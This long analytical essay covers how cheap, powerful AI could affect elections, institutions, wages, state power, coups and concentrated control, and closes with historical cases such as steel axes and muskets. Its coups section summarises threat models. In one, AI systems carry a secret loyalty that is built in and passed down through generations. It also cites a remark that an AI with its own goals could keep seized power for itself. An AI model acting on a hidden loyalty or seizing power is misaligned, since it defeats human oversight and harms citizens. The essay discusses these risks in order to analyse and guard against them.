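As a rough estimate for an election, suppose a campaign persuades 200,000 out of 10 million voters to chat with its AI, and each one-point shift on the scale changes 1% of their votes. That percentage is probably too high, since people hold firmer views about parties than about single policies. The lasting effect would then change 3,800 votes. The immediate effect would change 25,800 if every conversation took place just before the vote. Either could decide a very close race, but not an ordinary one.

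Reaching those 200,000 people would be the hard part. The participants were paid volunteers who gave a stranger about 14 minutes of attention, and few voters would do that for a campaign. Opponents can also use AI, which would cancel some of the effect. But people already talk to chatbots about politics without a campaign asking them to, and repeated conversations might have more effect than one. Hackenburg and colleagues note that labeling messages as AI-generated has not been shown to make them less persuasive, so a law requiring labels might change little.

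Cheap persuasion has benefits too. A small charity that can't afford professional fundraisers could compete with a large one. Voters who ask questions might end up better informed if the model is accurate, but accuracy varied widely in the experiments.

### Strain, failure or adjustment?

Some filters have failed: tailored proposals on Freelancer.com stopped predicting who would finish a job, and paying for bug reports stopped working for curl. The institutions that used them are under strain but still running, and have adjusted with varying success. It is plausible that AI will also overload courts and public consultations, but the measurements there are much weaker.

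Adjustment can have drawbacks even when it works. Since October 26, 2026, curl has handled all but its most serious flaws in public so that more people can help. Stenberg accepts that this gives attackers slightly more time to exploit those flaws, and he sees no way to avoid it.

Changing rules also takes time. Curl was able to change its rules three times in ten months because only a few maintainers had to agree. A court that wants new procedures or more judges may need a legislature to act, and by then the AI its rules were written for may be several generations old. The Freelancer.com data end in July 2024, when AI was good at writing proposals but much worse at doing the work. They are good evidence of what happens when writing takes little effort, but weaker evidence of what happens when expertise is easy to get.

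## What happens to ordinary people's income and bargaining power?

Most people live on wages, and employers pay wages because hiring a person is the cheapest way to get the work done. If AI can do the same work, the wage for it can't stay above the cost of the AI for long. Suppose $20 of computing can replace an hour of a bookkeeper's work. A bookkeeper who charges $30 an hour will lose customers to the AI, so $20 is the ceiling on the wage. If the price of that computing falls tenfold, the ceiling drops to $2. AI prices have been falling fivefold to tenfold a year, and at the faster rate that drop would take one year.

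Wages can be below the ceiling set by the AI's cost, so a $20 ceiling doesn't cut the pay of a bookkeeper who earns $15 an hour. Besides computing, that cost includes checking the AI's work and paying for the mistakes that get through, and these expenses fall more slowly than token prices. But the ceiling can weaken workers' bargaining power before any employer buys the AI. Once a good replacement costs $20 an hour, bookkeepers have little leverage when they strike or threaten to quit unless they get $25.

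### What can hold wages up?

Workers are best protected when their job includes a task that AI can't do. Suppose a building surveyor spends half the day inspecting houses and the other half writing reports. If AI takes over the reports, each surveyor can inspect twice as many houses, and surveys get cheaper. Firms then need 50% more surveyors if customers order three times as many surveys, but 40% fewer if customers order only 20% more.

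Some customers may simply prefer a human. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, give the example of athletes, whose audiences want to see people struggle and win. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, add priests, judges and lawmakers, and call these "nostalgic jobs". Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, doubts that such preferences would survive a large gap in quality. He asks whether parents would keep a sick child away from a far better AI doctor because it lacked the human touch. He is probably right about medicine, but less so about sport, where the point is to watch humans compete. Even if such jobs survive, their pay would fall if everyone who lost other work competed for them.

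A shortage of computing power also protects wages. As long as there aren't enough chips to do everybody's work, their owners will rent them to the highest bidders, and people will keep the work that is cheap for them to do. Thompson and colleagues cite a 2024 study of tasks that computer vision could already do. It estimated that human labor would remain cost-effective for decades even if the cost of automation halved every year. Language models have become cheaper much faster than that, so the estimate may not apply to office work.

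People have usually found new work after machines took over their old jobs, but Korinek and Suh argue that new jobs mostly recombine the same basic tasks. A prompt engineer, for example, decides what result is needed, writes an instruction, reads the output and tries again. If AI can do all the basic tasks, it can do the new jobs too. If it can do most but not all of the tasks, new jobs could still employ many people.

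### A race between automation and investment

Korinek and Suh model how these forces develop over time. They divide all work into small tasks that differ in how much computing they require. In their model, machines can do tasks that require more computing each year, and once machines can do a task, a unit of capital (machines, buildings and computers) does it as well as a unit of labor. The tasks are complements, so doing far more of one adds little unless the others grow too.

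Automation then affects wages in two opposite ways. It increases output, which makes the remaining human tasks more valuable, but it also crowds workers into fewer tasks. Labor earns more than capital only as long as:

*K*/*L* > *a*/(1 − *a*)

When machines can do half of all tasks, the economy needs more than one unit of capital for each unit of labor to keep wages above what a unit of capital earns. At 90% it needs more than nine, and at 99% more than 99. If investment can't keep up, wages fall to what a unit of capital earns, even though there are still tasks that only people can do.

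Wages can fall suddenly after a long rise. In one example with ten units of capital per unit of labor, wages rise until machines can do about 80% of tasks, then drop by about 85% before that share reaches 91%. Korinek and Suh also simulate four possible futures.

| Scenario | Speed of automation | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1% of the remaining tasks each year | Keep rising |
| Baseline AGI | All tasks within 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse |
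| Aggressive AGI | All tasks within 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | Many tasks quickly, the hardest ones slowly | Collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

The starting values in these simulations imply that a collapse leaves wages about 64% below their initial level. Output keeps growing, eventually by 18% a year in the two AGI scenarios. The last scenario, which is the closest to today's uneven AI, suggests that a collapse in wages could be severe but temporary. It also shows that AI can cause a collapse without doing everything. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) also says that wages may fall if automation is too fast, even if it is never complete.

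Different assumptions can make the outlook for wages better or worse. If the owners of a fixed resource such as minerals receive 10% of income, wages peak after about ten years even in the business-as-usual scenario. If AI also speeds up research, higher productivity can raise wages again after a collapse. Korinek and Suh leave combining the two effects to others, so their model can't predict wages, though it can show what they depend on.

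The model also understates how hard the transition would be. Its one typical household owns all the capital and supplies all the labor, so the household's total income can rise even when its wages collapse. Most real households own little capital apart from a home. The model also assumes that everyone finds work at the going wage. Real workers might refuse a job that paid 64% less, or a minimum-wage law might prevent an employer from offering it, so some of the damage would be unemployment.

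A government could slow automation to protect wages. In the 20-year scenario, a government that wanted wages to grow as fast as possible would start slowing automation in about year 14. This would reduce output only slightly at first, but eventually the economy would give up almost all of the output it could have had.

### Work after AI can do everything essential

Restrepo focuses more on where wages end up. He assumes that AI can do every kind of work, given enough computing power, and that the supply of computing power grows without limit. He calls work "bottleneck" if it has to expand for the economy to keep growing, as energy production does, and "supplementary" if it doesn't, as with crafts and hospitality.

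In the long run in Restrepo's model, AI does all the bottleneck work, sometimes alongside people, and some supplementary work may remain entirely human. Nobody earns more than the value of the computing that could replace them. This is the bookkeeper's ceiling, but here it doesn't fall to zero, because cheaper AI also makes goods cheaper. If AI made everything and improved tenfold at every kind of work, the ceiling would fall from $20 to $2, but prices would fall tenfold too, so the bookkeeper could buy as much as before. If AI improved only at bookkeeping, the bookkeeper's wage would fall and grocery prices would hardly change.

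Restrepo concludes that total wages would be no lower than in an economy without AI. Suppose a representative group of workers set up a zone with no AI and produced everything the old way. They would earn what people earned before AI, so employers in a competitive economy would have to pay them at least that much to keep them.

The argument covers wages as a whole, so many individuals could still lose income. It also compares a fully automated economy with one that has no computing, while today's economy is already partly automated. Thompson and colleagues therefore doubt that workers would gain from here on. They also worry that the owners of AI could gain enough political power to pay workers less than their work is worth.

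People in a zone without AI would also need farmland and energy, and would have to outbid the AI economy for them. Restrepo accepts that wages alone could then fall, but argues that wages plus income from land and other scarce resources would still rise. That rise would help landlords, who own some of those resources, but not tenants who live on wages alone.

Workers become a smaller part of the economy even if nobody gets poorer. Suppose all human work is worth 100 units of computing. If the economy also has 100 units of actual computing, labor can earn at most half of total income. If it has 9,900 units, labor can earn at most 1%, even though nobody's wage has changed. Restrepo points out that the economy would collapse if half of all people stopped working today, but would hardly be affected in the future his model describes.

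### Why speed matters

The speed of the change matters even if wages end up in the same place. In Restrepo's model, wages change smoothly when computing is scarce, because firms can automate only as fast as they get chips. When computing is plentiful and AI's abilities are the limit, firms adopt each new ability at once, so a group of workers takes an immediate pay cut when its last protected task is automated. Sudden, cheap access to very powerful AI would be much closer to the second case.

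Slow change is easier partly because people retire. If careers last 40 years and workers' ages are evenly spread, 2.5% of an occupation's present workers retire each year. If employers stop hiring, the occupation can halve in 20 years without anyone losing a job. If AI halved the need for its workers in two years, only about 5% would have retired by then, and another 45% would have to find other work.

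*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) calls it plausible that transition costs rise with the speed of change. It cites the China shock, the rapid growth of Chinese imports that hit American manufacturing from the late 1990s. The economists Daron Acemoglu, David Autor and colleagues estimated that the United States lost 2 to 2.4 million jobs to the shock between 1999 and 2011, less than 2% of employment. Contrary to what many economists had expected, a lot of the workers didn't move to other industries or towns. Employment in the worst-hit areas was still depressed in 2019, almost a decade after import growth had leveled off.

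AI might do less damage to any one town than Chinese imports did, because office jobs are more spread out than furniture factories. But a factory worker who lost a job to those imports could look for one in an industry that didn't compete with China. If AI becomes able to do accounting, paralegal work and customer service within the same two years, an accountant will have fewer other jobs to move into. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, also warn that faster AI progress would leave less time to prepare for disruption in the labor market.

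### What payrolls show so far

The most detailed evidence on jobs comes from the American payroll company ADP. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026, with 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month. They ranked occupations by exposure, meaning how much of the work language models could do. From ChatGPT's release in November 2022 to June 2026, total employment at these firms rose by about 6%. It rose by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations, so there is no sign of general job losses.

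Workers aged 22 to 25 did worse. Their employment fell by about 11% in the two-fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and rose by about 10% in the rest. Their employment in the exposed occupations is therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others (0.89/1.10 ≈ 0.81). A year earlier the gap was 15%. Employers mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more, and base pay changed little. The losses were concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks, while employment was flat or rising where they use it mainly to assist workers.

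It isn't clear how much of this is due to AI. Some Google economists blamed interest rates, Fortune (2026) reports, but the gap kept widening long after rates had peaked. Other doubts are harder to dismiss. The gap shrinks after adjusting for the education each occupation requires, and it is larger in the ADP data than in national surveys. Some of the divergence also began before ChatGPT came out on November 30, 2022. SIEPR, an economic research institute at Stanford, notes that other researchers have found similar effects on hiring in the United States and Britain beginning in 2022, which is suspiciously early for AI to be the cause. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their results early indicators and don't claim that AI caused them.

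AI seems to have increased how much code people write more than how much they get done. Cunningham and colleagues report that lines of code merged per engineer per day at Anthropic rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. Anthropic's staff put their own productivity gain at about fourfold, which Cunningham and colleagues consider very likely an overestimate. Technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. Writing code is only one step in making a product, and someone still has to decide what to build, test it and find customers.

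These studies are good evidence that mass replacement of workers hasn't begun, but much weaker evidence about whether it could, because they measure the gradual adoption of AI that still needs a lot of supervision. If Korinek and Suh's model is roughly right, wages can rise until shortly before they collapse, so steady pay today is consistent with a later collapse or with none. The payroll data are more useful for predicting who would be hurt first. If employers react to AI by cutting entry-level jobs, unemployment among experienced workers will be a late warning sign.

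### The intelligence curse

Governments also depend on people's work. In the United States, taxes on personal incomes and payrolls provide more than 80% of federal revenue, so a government that lets its workers become sick or badly educated eventually loses money. Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine argue in *The Intelligence Curse*, a 2025 essay series, that if AI did the work and its owners paid the taxes, states and companies would have less reason to invest in ordinary people or listen to them.

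The name comes from the resource curse, the idea that governments with plenty of oil or minerals can neglect their citizens because they don't need to tax them. Equatorial Guinea discovered large oil reserves in the 1990s and became one of the richest countries per person in Africa, but much of its population stayed poor. The same president has ruled since 1979.

Other countries have avoided this. Norway was already a stable democracy with a working tax system when it found oil in 1969. It saves most of its oil revenue in a public fund and still taxes wages heavily. Botswana had been independent for only a year when geologists found diamonds there in 1967, yet it has held regular elections ever since, and in 2024 voters removed the party that had governed since independence. So institutions don't have to be very old to withstand resource wealth.

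Researchers who have compared many countries disagree about how strong the resource curse is. The political scientist Michael Ross found in 2001 that oil wealth was associated with less democracy. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo challenged this in 2011, using data on each country over time, going back to 1800. In a 2014 reply, Ross and Jørgen Andersen argued that oil became an obstacle to democracy only after the 1970s, when many governments took over their oil industries from foreign companies. If they are right, the political effect of oil wealth depends heavily on who collects the money. AI revenue would at first go to private companies, many of them in a few countries. Governments elsewhere could lose their wage taxes without gaining AI revenue to replace them.

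Norway and Botswana, democracies that handled resource wealth well, are only a partial test of the intelligence curse, because natural resources bring in money but don't do people's jobs. Norway's government can pay for hospitals with oil revenue, but it still needs nurses to work in them. It also needs police and soldiers, who can refuse orders. The intelligence curse is a reasonable worry, but its central claim is untested because no country has yet had a government that could do without both its citizens' taxes and their work.

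Labor receives about 66% of income at the start of Korinek and Suh's simulations, so if output grew tenfold, a tax of 6.6% would be enough to replace everything people used to earn from work. But at 18% growth a year, output takes about 14 years to grow tenfold, while in the aggressive scenario wages collapse after three years, so the tax would have to be far higher early on.

Restrepo suggests either a universal income or treating computing as a public resource and distributing the income from it. Alaska has done something similar with oil since 1982, paying residents a yearly dividend from a state fund. In 2016, after oil revenue fell, the governor cut the payment roughly in half. Most Alaskans had other income, but people who lived entirely on such a dividend couldn't respond to a cut by working more or going on strike. People would probably get better terms by negotiating their share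 while employers and governments still need their work.

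## Would governments lose control, or gain too much of it?

A deal over who gets the income from AI is worth little unless a government can collect the taxes and citizens can make it keep its promises. Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue more broadly in *The Narrow Corridor* (2019) that people are free only where the state and society are both strong and roughly equal in power. A state that is too weak can't keep order or protect rights, and one much stronger than society can do what it likes to people.

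Acemoglu and Robinson call the state Leviathan, after Thomas Hobbes, and distinguish several kinds. *Mapping the Narrow Corridor with Large Language Models* (2026) gives Britain and the United States as examples of a "shackled" Leviathan, a capable state that an organised society holds in check. Its examples of a despotic Leviathan are China since 1949 and Iran since 1979, and it describes the state in the Democratic Republic of Congo as close to absent. The language models used in the paper were probably trained on text about Acemoglu and Robinson's book, so their agreement with the theory is weak evidence for it.

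Countries can leave the corridor because the state and society both keep trying to gain power, and new technology can help either. Factories brought workers together in large numbers, which made mass protest easier to organise and harder to suppress. Democracies adapted partly through social insurance and collective bargaining. In *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025) apply the theory to AI and see two ways out of the corridor. Cheap AI could let citizens and companies gain power faster than the state, or it could let the state watch and govern people without their consent. Bullock warns in *Future-Proofing Governance in the Age of AGI* that governments risk losing control if they adopt AI too slowly and ruling without consent if they adopt it too fast.

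### When the state falls behind

Tax offices, police forces and regulators mostly deal with people and companies that act slowly, are few enough to check, and have names and addresses. A government can regulate only what it can measure, so it keeps registers of births and deaths and makes firms report their finances. The political scientist James C. Scott called this making society "legible".

Bullock and colleagues expect an arms race between governments trying to see what people are doing and people trying to hide it. A person with good AI could invent identities, set up dozens of companies and move money among them in ways that few inspectors could follow. Even if nobody hid anything, billions of AI agents doing business for their users could produce more activity than any government office could check.

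Fraud pays better when inspectors are overloaded. Suppose a tax office can inspect 1,000 companies a year and 10,000 look suspicious. A fraudulent company has a 10% chance of being inspected. If the fine is $100,000, the expected fine is $10,000, so a fraud that brings in $5,000 isn't worth attempting. If AI helps people set up so many companies that 100,000 look suspicious, the chance falls to 1% and the expected fine to $1,000, and the same fraud becomes profitable.

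Tax authorities can use AI too. The US tax authority audits many low-income families who claim the Earned Income Tax Credit, partly because their returns are simple enough for its old software to check. Better AI could examine the complicated returns of rich people as well. But finding fraud isn't enough to stop it. Bullock and colleagues cite a field test in which a model identified bogus firms and inspectors confirmed that they didn't exist. The tax department was still slow and inconsistent in acting, because it had no clear process for following up.

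Police and regulators also need to know whom to punish. A court can order somebody to shut down an AI agent but can't deter the agent, so the threat of punishment has to fall on its owner, who may be hard to find if the agent runs on a rented server abroad. One remedy is to tie every agent to a verified person or company. Bullock and colleagues consider stronger identity checks essential, but they warn that these could lead to constant tracking. They suggest services that would let people reveal only the part of their identity that a transaction requires. Without such a safeguard, a government that used identity checks to enforce its laws could gain too much control over its citizens.

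Where public protection fails, people who can afford it buy their own. South Africa has several times as many private security guards as police officers. Private companies also make rules that legislatures haven't. For instance, OpenAI and Anthropic decide which customers they trust with their strongest hacking models.

Private rules can work well. On the social network X, users can add corrections to posts, and the system favors corrections that people on different political sides find helpful. Anyone can inspect the algorithm. But customers can't vote out a company's managers, and people who can't pay get less protection. Those who do pay may resent paying taxes for a police force they rarely use, which would weaken the state further. A government could keep its parliament and elections while companies made most of the rules that affected people. Bullock and colleagues give reasons to expect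 state authority to decline but no measurements, so this path remains speculative.

### When the state can watch everyone

Surveillance used to need a lot of staff. A city could install thousands of cameras, but the police usually watched the recordings only after someone reported a crime. AI can check every camera continuously, so a state can enforce laws it used to enforce only occasionally.

Automatic enforcement could make a tolerable law oppressive. In 2022 Tesla recalled its Full Self-Driving software because it let cars roll through stop signs, as many human drivers do when an intersection is empty. If the fine is $100, a driver who does this five times a week would pay $52 a year on average if the police caught one offense in 500, and $26,000 if they caught every one. Bullock and colleagues hope that automatic enforcement would push legislatures to rewrite laws that depend on leniency,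 but people would live under the old laws until then.

Automation also changes who makes decisions inside government. An official who meets the public can make an exception, or question an instruction that seems wrong. If an agency hands that work to AI, a few people who control the system can decide how it treats everybody. Bullock and colleagues think more capable AI could be fairer than today's rigid software because it could consider unusual circumstances. This seems plausible, but the people in control would still have to want fairer decisions.

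A state could also become despotic toward some people and nearly absent for others at the same time. For example, it might monitor benefit claimants closely but fail to tax a company whose AI moves profits around faster than auditors can follow.

### Bostrom's remedy

Bostrom argues that if his vulnerable world hypothesis is true, only a much stronger state could make the world safe in general. Punishment doesn't deter people who will destroy cities whatever happens to them, so the police would have to stop nearly every attack in advance. Every country would need this kind of policing, because a pathogen released in one could kill billions of people in others. Bostrom therefore concludes that safety would also require global governance strong enough to make every state police its own territory and to stop states from using weapons this destructive themselves.

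His example of preventive policing is the "High-tech Panopticon". Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones that send encrypted video and sound to computers, where AI classifies what the wearer is doing. If something looks suspicious, an official watches the video and can question the wearer or send a drone or the police. People may take the tag off only in places with enough other sensors. The system blurs intimate body parts, can hide names and faces until an investigation needs them, and monitors the officials for abuse.

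Bostrom calculates that at $140 per person a year, watching everyone on Earth would cost less than 1% of world GDP. Errors might be a bigger obstacle than money. If the software wrongly flagged one person in 1,000 each day, a population of 8 billion would produce 8 million false alarms a day. At ten minutes each, reviewing them would take about 170,000 officials, which is manageable. But if the officials wrongly ordered an arrest in just one of every 10,000 false alarms, the police would arrest 292,000 innocent people a year. If one person in a million were a real plotter and the police caught all 8,000, they would arrest about 36 innocent people for each plotter. Bostrom thinks the public would accept even 100 innocent arrests per plotter after losing a few great cities.

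The more serious objection is that a government could use the system for other purposes. Bostrom accepts that it could protect a despot from rebellion and make people afraid to say anything unusual. World government has a similar problem, because if a bad ideology or a special interest captured it, no other country would be left to try something different. He claims only that the hypothesis is a reason to want more surveillance and global governance than one otherwise would, not that the benefits outweigh these dangers.

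Bostrom argues against waiting until a specific threat appears, because a reliable system would take years to build and the warning might come only hours or days before an attack. A government could build the system early and leave most of it switched off. He quotes Julian Sanchez's objection that such a system would be hard to dismantle and would tempt later governments, and he suggests requiring several independent parties to approve its use. He also argues that a careful project begun in calm times could prevent a worse one begun in a panic. His point about timing is fair, but it assumes that the safeguards would survive a later panic.

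The tag could also miss misuse of AI. Bostrom thinks it would make breaking encryption unnecessary because it can see what people type, but somebody could give an AI agent one harmless-looking instruction and let it work for days on a rented machine. To catch that, the authorities would have to monitor computers as closely as people.

Until stronger institutions exist, Bostrom suggests starting with narrower measures, such as tracking laboratory equipment, checking the backgrounds of some laboratory staff and improving air filtration. These measures protect against fewer threats than the Panopticon would, but they don't involve watching the whole population.

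### Seizing a state without soldiers

A state with these powers would be more dangerous if the wrong people controlled it, and AI could also make the state easier to seize. At present, nobody can take or hold a country alone, because even dictators need soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom can refuse to cooperate. Sixty troops deposed the president of Dahomey, now Benin, in 1967, and ten soldiers carried out Ghana's 1981 coup, but groups this small succeed only if the rest of the army doesn't stop them. Mature democracies rarely have military coups, because soldiers tend to be loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too.

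Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, describe three ways in which AI better than human experts could remove this protection:

- **Open loyalty.** A head of state insists that military robots obey the commander-in-chief. The robots' designers also train them to follow the law, but don't settle what they should do when the two conflict.
- **Secret loyalty.** The head of an AI company tells the AI systems that do its research to build a hidden loyalty into the next generation. Each generation passes it on, until the systems that control weapons have it too.
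- **Exclusive access.** A few people keep the best AI for hacking, strategy and weapons design. They use it to take over an army's robots, or to build a force of their own in secret.

An elected leader might not need robots. Governments often have legal powers they don't fully use because they lack staff. With enough AI officials, a leader could watch opponents, take them to court selectively and remove checks on power one at a time. Strikes would do little to stop this, because AI could do the strikers' work. The intelligence curse would weaken resistance further, since the government would no longer depend on citizens' taxes.

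All of this requires AI far beyond today's, and the military routes mostly require armies to deploy fully autonomous weapons. Davidson and colleagues expect armies to be cautious but think competition between countries could rush them. Robots that reliably refused illegal orders could also make coups harder, since human soldiers sometimes obey such orders. But in a constitutional crisis people disagree about what is legal, and the leader who wants the robots' loyalty may have a say in how the robots decide. According to a comment on the forum LessWrong under *AI-enabled coups*, plotters would also have to trust their AI to seize power for them, which would make it easy for an AI with other goals to keep that power for itself.

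Wide access could prevent some of these coups. Davidson and colleagues think a small group would find it hard to take over a country if everyone had the same capabilities. Independent auditors with equally good AI could look for secret loyalties, and defenders could find the flaws in an army's software before the plotters did.

But wide access to the model would do little against a group that already had most of the weapons and computing power, because a copy of the model doesn't come with drones, factories or a data center. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate that by 2030 the largest AI company will have computing power equal to 100 million H100s, a chip widely used for AI. They calculate that this would be enough to run between 1 million and 10 billion AI workers if AI used computing as efficiently as a human brain. Someone with the same model on a home computer could run a few at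 most.

Companies also use their best models for months before releasing them. Davidson estimates a 40% chance that, once AI fully automates AI research, three years' worth of AI progress will happen within four months. A delay of a few months would then leave everyone else far behind. The evidence on whether fewer companies will control the best AI is mixed. The cost of training frontier models is growing about 2.5-fold a year, but the number of groups with models among the most expensive to train rose from four in 2000–2020 to more than twenty afterwards.

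Power could become concentrated without a coup. Carvalho (2025) of Oxford University describes a "tail risk" in which human-level AI concentrates the world economy in a few hands and breaks democratic institutions.

### The case for a monopoly

Some people would accept concentrated power in exchange for safety. Suppose AI makes it possible to design a weapon that is cheap, devastating and impossible to defend against at a reasonable cost. Suppose also that each state or person with the weapon has a 0.1% chance of using it in any year. With two such actors, the chance of at least one use in ten years is about 2%. With nine it is about 9%, and with 1,000 it is over 99.9%. Deterrence might keep the chance low for a few states, but not for thousands of people, some of whom don't care whether they survive.

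Nobody can take back such a capability once it has spread, so on this argument a central authority has to restrict it before then. The authority needs a large enough lead in AI to find and stop anyone who tries to build the weapon. Other people can still use powerful AI for medicine or education, but only in versions that refuse dangerous work. Supporters add that life under the monopoly might be comfortable. If AI makes goods abundant, a few generous rulers could provide for everyone while giving up very little of their own wealth.

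The argument requires only one weapon of this kind, so it's hard to dismiss, but it doesn't show that one group must control all of the most powerful AI. If the weapon is a pathogen, screening DNA orders and tracking laboratory equipment might stop most attackers, and would not give anyone the means to rule a country. The argument for a monopoly is strongest for weapons that need only common materials, like the bombs in Bostrom's thought experiment, but nobody knows whether AI will lead to any such weapons.

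The promise of comfort is weaker because nobody could make the rulers keep it, and their successors might be less generous. Even if every ruler kept the promise, people who lived comfortably but could never remove their rulers would be permanently disempowered, which is itself an existential catastrophe.

A monopoly would also be hard to establish and keep. A rival state that expected to fall permanently behind would have a reason to attack while it still could. If the cost of building dangerous AI kept falling, the authority enforcing the monopoly would have to watch smaller and smaller groups, until it needed to monitor almost everyone. Spies and coup plotters would also have only one project to target.

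The dilemma is worst when attackers have the advantage. Wide access is then dangerous because any one of many people could use the weapon, but a monopoly is also dangerous because its owners could use it against everyone else, who would have no defense. If defenders have the advantage, wide access is safer and there is much less need for a monopoly.

### Several holders instead of one

Dividing control among a few accountable holders could reduce both dangers, but the effect depends on whether they have separate copies or share one system. Suppose each holder independently has a 5% chance of trying to misuse the system and a 5% chance of failing to act in a real emergency.

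| Arrangement | Chance of misuse | Chance of no response in an emergency |
|---|---|---|
| One holder | 5% | 5% |
| Three holders, each with a copy | 14% | 0.01% |
| Three holders, all of whom must agree | 0.01% | 14% |
| Three holders, any two of whom must agree | 0.7% | 0.7% |

Giving three holders a copy of the system each makes misuse more likely than leaving it with one, if the others can't defend themselves. Requiring two of the three to agree makes both misuse and paralysis less likely. The percentages are invented and depend heavily on the holders being independent. Three officials whom the same president can dismiss would behave more like one holder, and so would three agencies that took advice from the same AI.

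Joint approval suits surveillance and the most dangerous weapons, where a single misuse could be disastrous. Separate copies are better for auditing and legal work, because a parliament can't check the government with an AI that the government can switch off. Similarly, Davidson and colleagues recommend that companies share capabilities with several independent groups and that armies buy AI from more than one supplier. They also say no single person should direct enough military AI to stage a coup. If a government insists on one central project, they want it to include protections against coups from the start.

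Rules like these work only while nobody is strong enough to ignore them. Rules between countries would also need inspections that rival governments trusted. Davidson and colleagues think a determined leader might remove many of the safeguards, but that one person would find it harder to remove others, such as legislative oversight. They also argue that even powerful leaders have a reason to agree to such rules while they don't know who will end up with the strongest AI. A leader who expects to have it has much less reason to agree.

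## What happened when earlier societies suddenly received a cheap, powerful tool?

Several societies have received a cheap, powerful tool within a generation, and one armed itself within weeks. None of those tools was much like AI, but these cases show what people do when something scarce is suddenly easy to get. The table includes nuclear weapons because they didn't spread widely, although most experts expected them to.

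| Case | What became cheap | How fast | Who had it first | What happened | Reversed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yir Yoront, Australia | Steel axes | About 20 years | Missions and people they favored | Disputed: collapse or adaptation | No, steel replaced stone |
| New Zealand | Muskets | About 15 years | Northern tribes, especially Ngāpuhi | Thousands to tens of thousands of deaths | The wars ended, but new boundaries stayed |
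| Albania | Army rifles | Weeks | Whoever reached the depots | About 2,000 deaths | The state recovered, but most guns didn't come back |
| Europe after 1450 | Printed text | Decades | Cities near Mainz | Protestantism spread faster | No |
| Germany and Rwanda | Broadcast propaganda | Months to years | Governments and their allies | More support for persecution and killing | The regimes fell, but radio stayed |
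| 116 countries | Mobile internet | About ten years | Varied by region | Lower approval of governments | Not so far |
| Nuclear weapons | Nothing: bomb fuel stayed scarce | Eight decades | United States | Nine nuclear-armed states | South Africa gave up its bombs |

### Steel axes on Cape York

The Yir Yoront lived on the west coast of Cape York, in northern Australia, where there was no good stone for axes. The American anthropologist Lauriston Sharp worked among them and their neighbors from 1933 to 1935, and in 1952 he published an article about the effects of steel axes on the Yir Yoront. *The Revolution of the Ax* (Métraux, 1959) summarises the case. Men traded spears tipped with stingray barbs for stone axes from distant partners, much of it at initiation festivals. Only men owned axes, but women used them most and had to borrow them from a husband, father or uncle. Young men had to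 ask their elders too, so anyone who asked for an axe was acknowledging the owner's authority.

Then missionaries began giving steel axes, as wages or gifts, to women and adolescents as well as men. Older men became dependent on people who used to ask them for favors. Trading partners had less reason to meet, the festivals got duller, and theft increased. People did have more free time, but Sharp thought they spent most of it sleeping.

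Sharp was most worried about religion. Each clan had its own totems, which were animals, objects or activities that myths connected to its ancestors and land. One clan claimed the steel axe because the stone axe was its totem, and another claimed it because its totem was a ghost associated with white people. Sharp concluded that the belief system had no place for the steel axe or the many other new things arriving. He predicted that people would abandon the system entirely and that missionaries would have to help them build a new one.

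In *Goods and Gods*, Taylor describes going back in 1968 to check Sharp's prediction. He worked at Edward River, a mission settlement of about 280 people that included some Yir Yoront and most of the neighboring groups Sharp had studied. Children and adults could still name their totems without hesitation, and men still owned the axes, which women had to borrow. The mission's records of some 270 baptisms and thousands of communions seemed to confirm the prediction, but church attendance had collapsed soon after the government took over the settlement.

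People had changed their myths to fit the new facts. In a myth that Taylor recorded in 1969, God gives the ancestors guns, books and pencils, and they hand them back because writing is too hard. When people had no myth for something, such as the feral pig, they assumed that white people had one. They also invented rituals. Once the government built permanent houses, families could no longer abandon their homes after a death, so people in the settlement developed a "house opening" ceremony that combined old sacred dances with Torres Strait Islander-style dancing.

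Taylor thinks Sharp read too much into one list. A clan of about 40 people had given Sharp more than 220 totems, which suggested to him that the clans together had a complete catalogue of the world, with no room for anything new. Taylor could never collect a list nearly as long. He reads totems as labels for episodes in a story, and people can always add another episode. He attributes the anxiety Sharp saw to the temporary problem of getting a regular supply of European goods.

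This is good evidence against the predicted collapse, but the community still fared badly. The last big initiation ceremony at the settlement was in 1946. By 1988 the community had serious problems with alcohol, violence and neglect of children and old people, and Taylor writes that tradition had no remedy for them. He doesn't trace their causes. Many Yir Yoront also lived at another settlement 65 km to the south, which he didn't study. According to About the North's *Yir-Yoront*, only 15 people still spoke the language in 1991.

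### Muskets in New Zealand

The first muskets in New Zealand had little effect on who won battles. In 1807 or 1808, Ngāpuhi, a northern tribe with a few guns, lost a battle to Ngāti Whātua, who fought with traditional weapons. By about 1818 Ngāpuhi had many more guns, and in 1821 their chief Hongi Hika came back from overseas with hundreds. According to Keane's *Musket wars*, they attacked and defeated five other tribes or groups of tribes over the next six years.

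The other tribes then had to catch up. They traded pigs and potatoes for muskets, so they worked much harder to produce this food until they had enough guns. They also learned new tactics and built fortifications that protected them from gunfire. The fighting spread outward as groups that had lost to a better-armed enemy went on to attack weaker ones. Waikato, which Ngāpuhi had defeated, later held off northern invaders and attacked tribes in Taranaki. Ngāti Toa, whom Waikato had driven out in 1821, moved south and captured much of the northern South Island.

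In 1835 two Māori tribes from mainland New Zealand, armed with muskets, invaded the Chatham Islands, about 800 km to the east. The Moriori who lived there had a long-standing law against killing. The invaders conquered them, killed some and enslaved the rest. Of about 1,700 Moriori, roughly 100 were left by the early 1860s, though disease also killed many.

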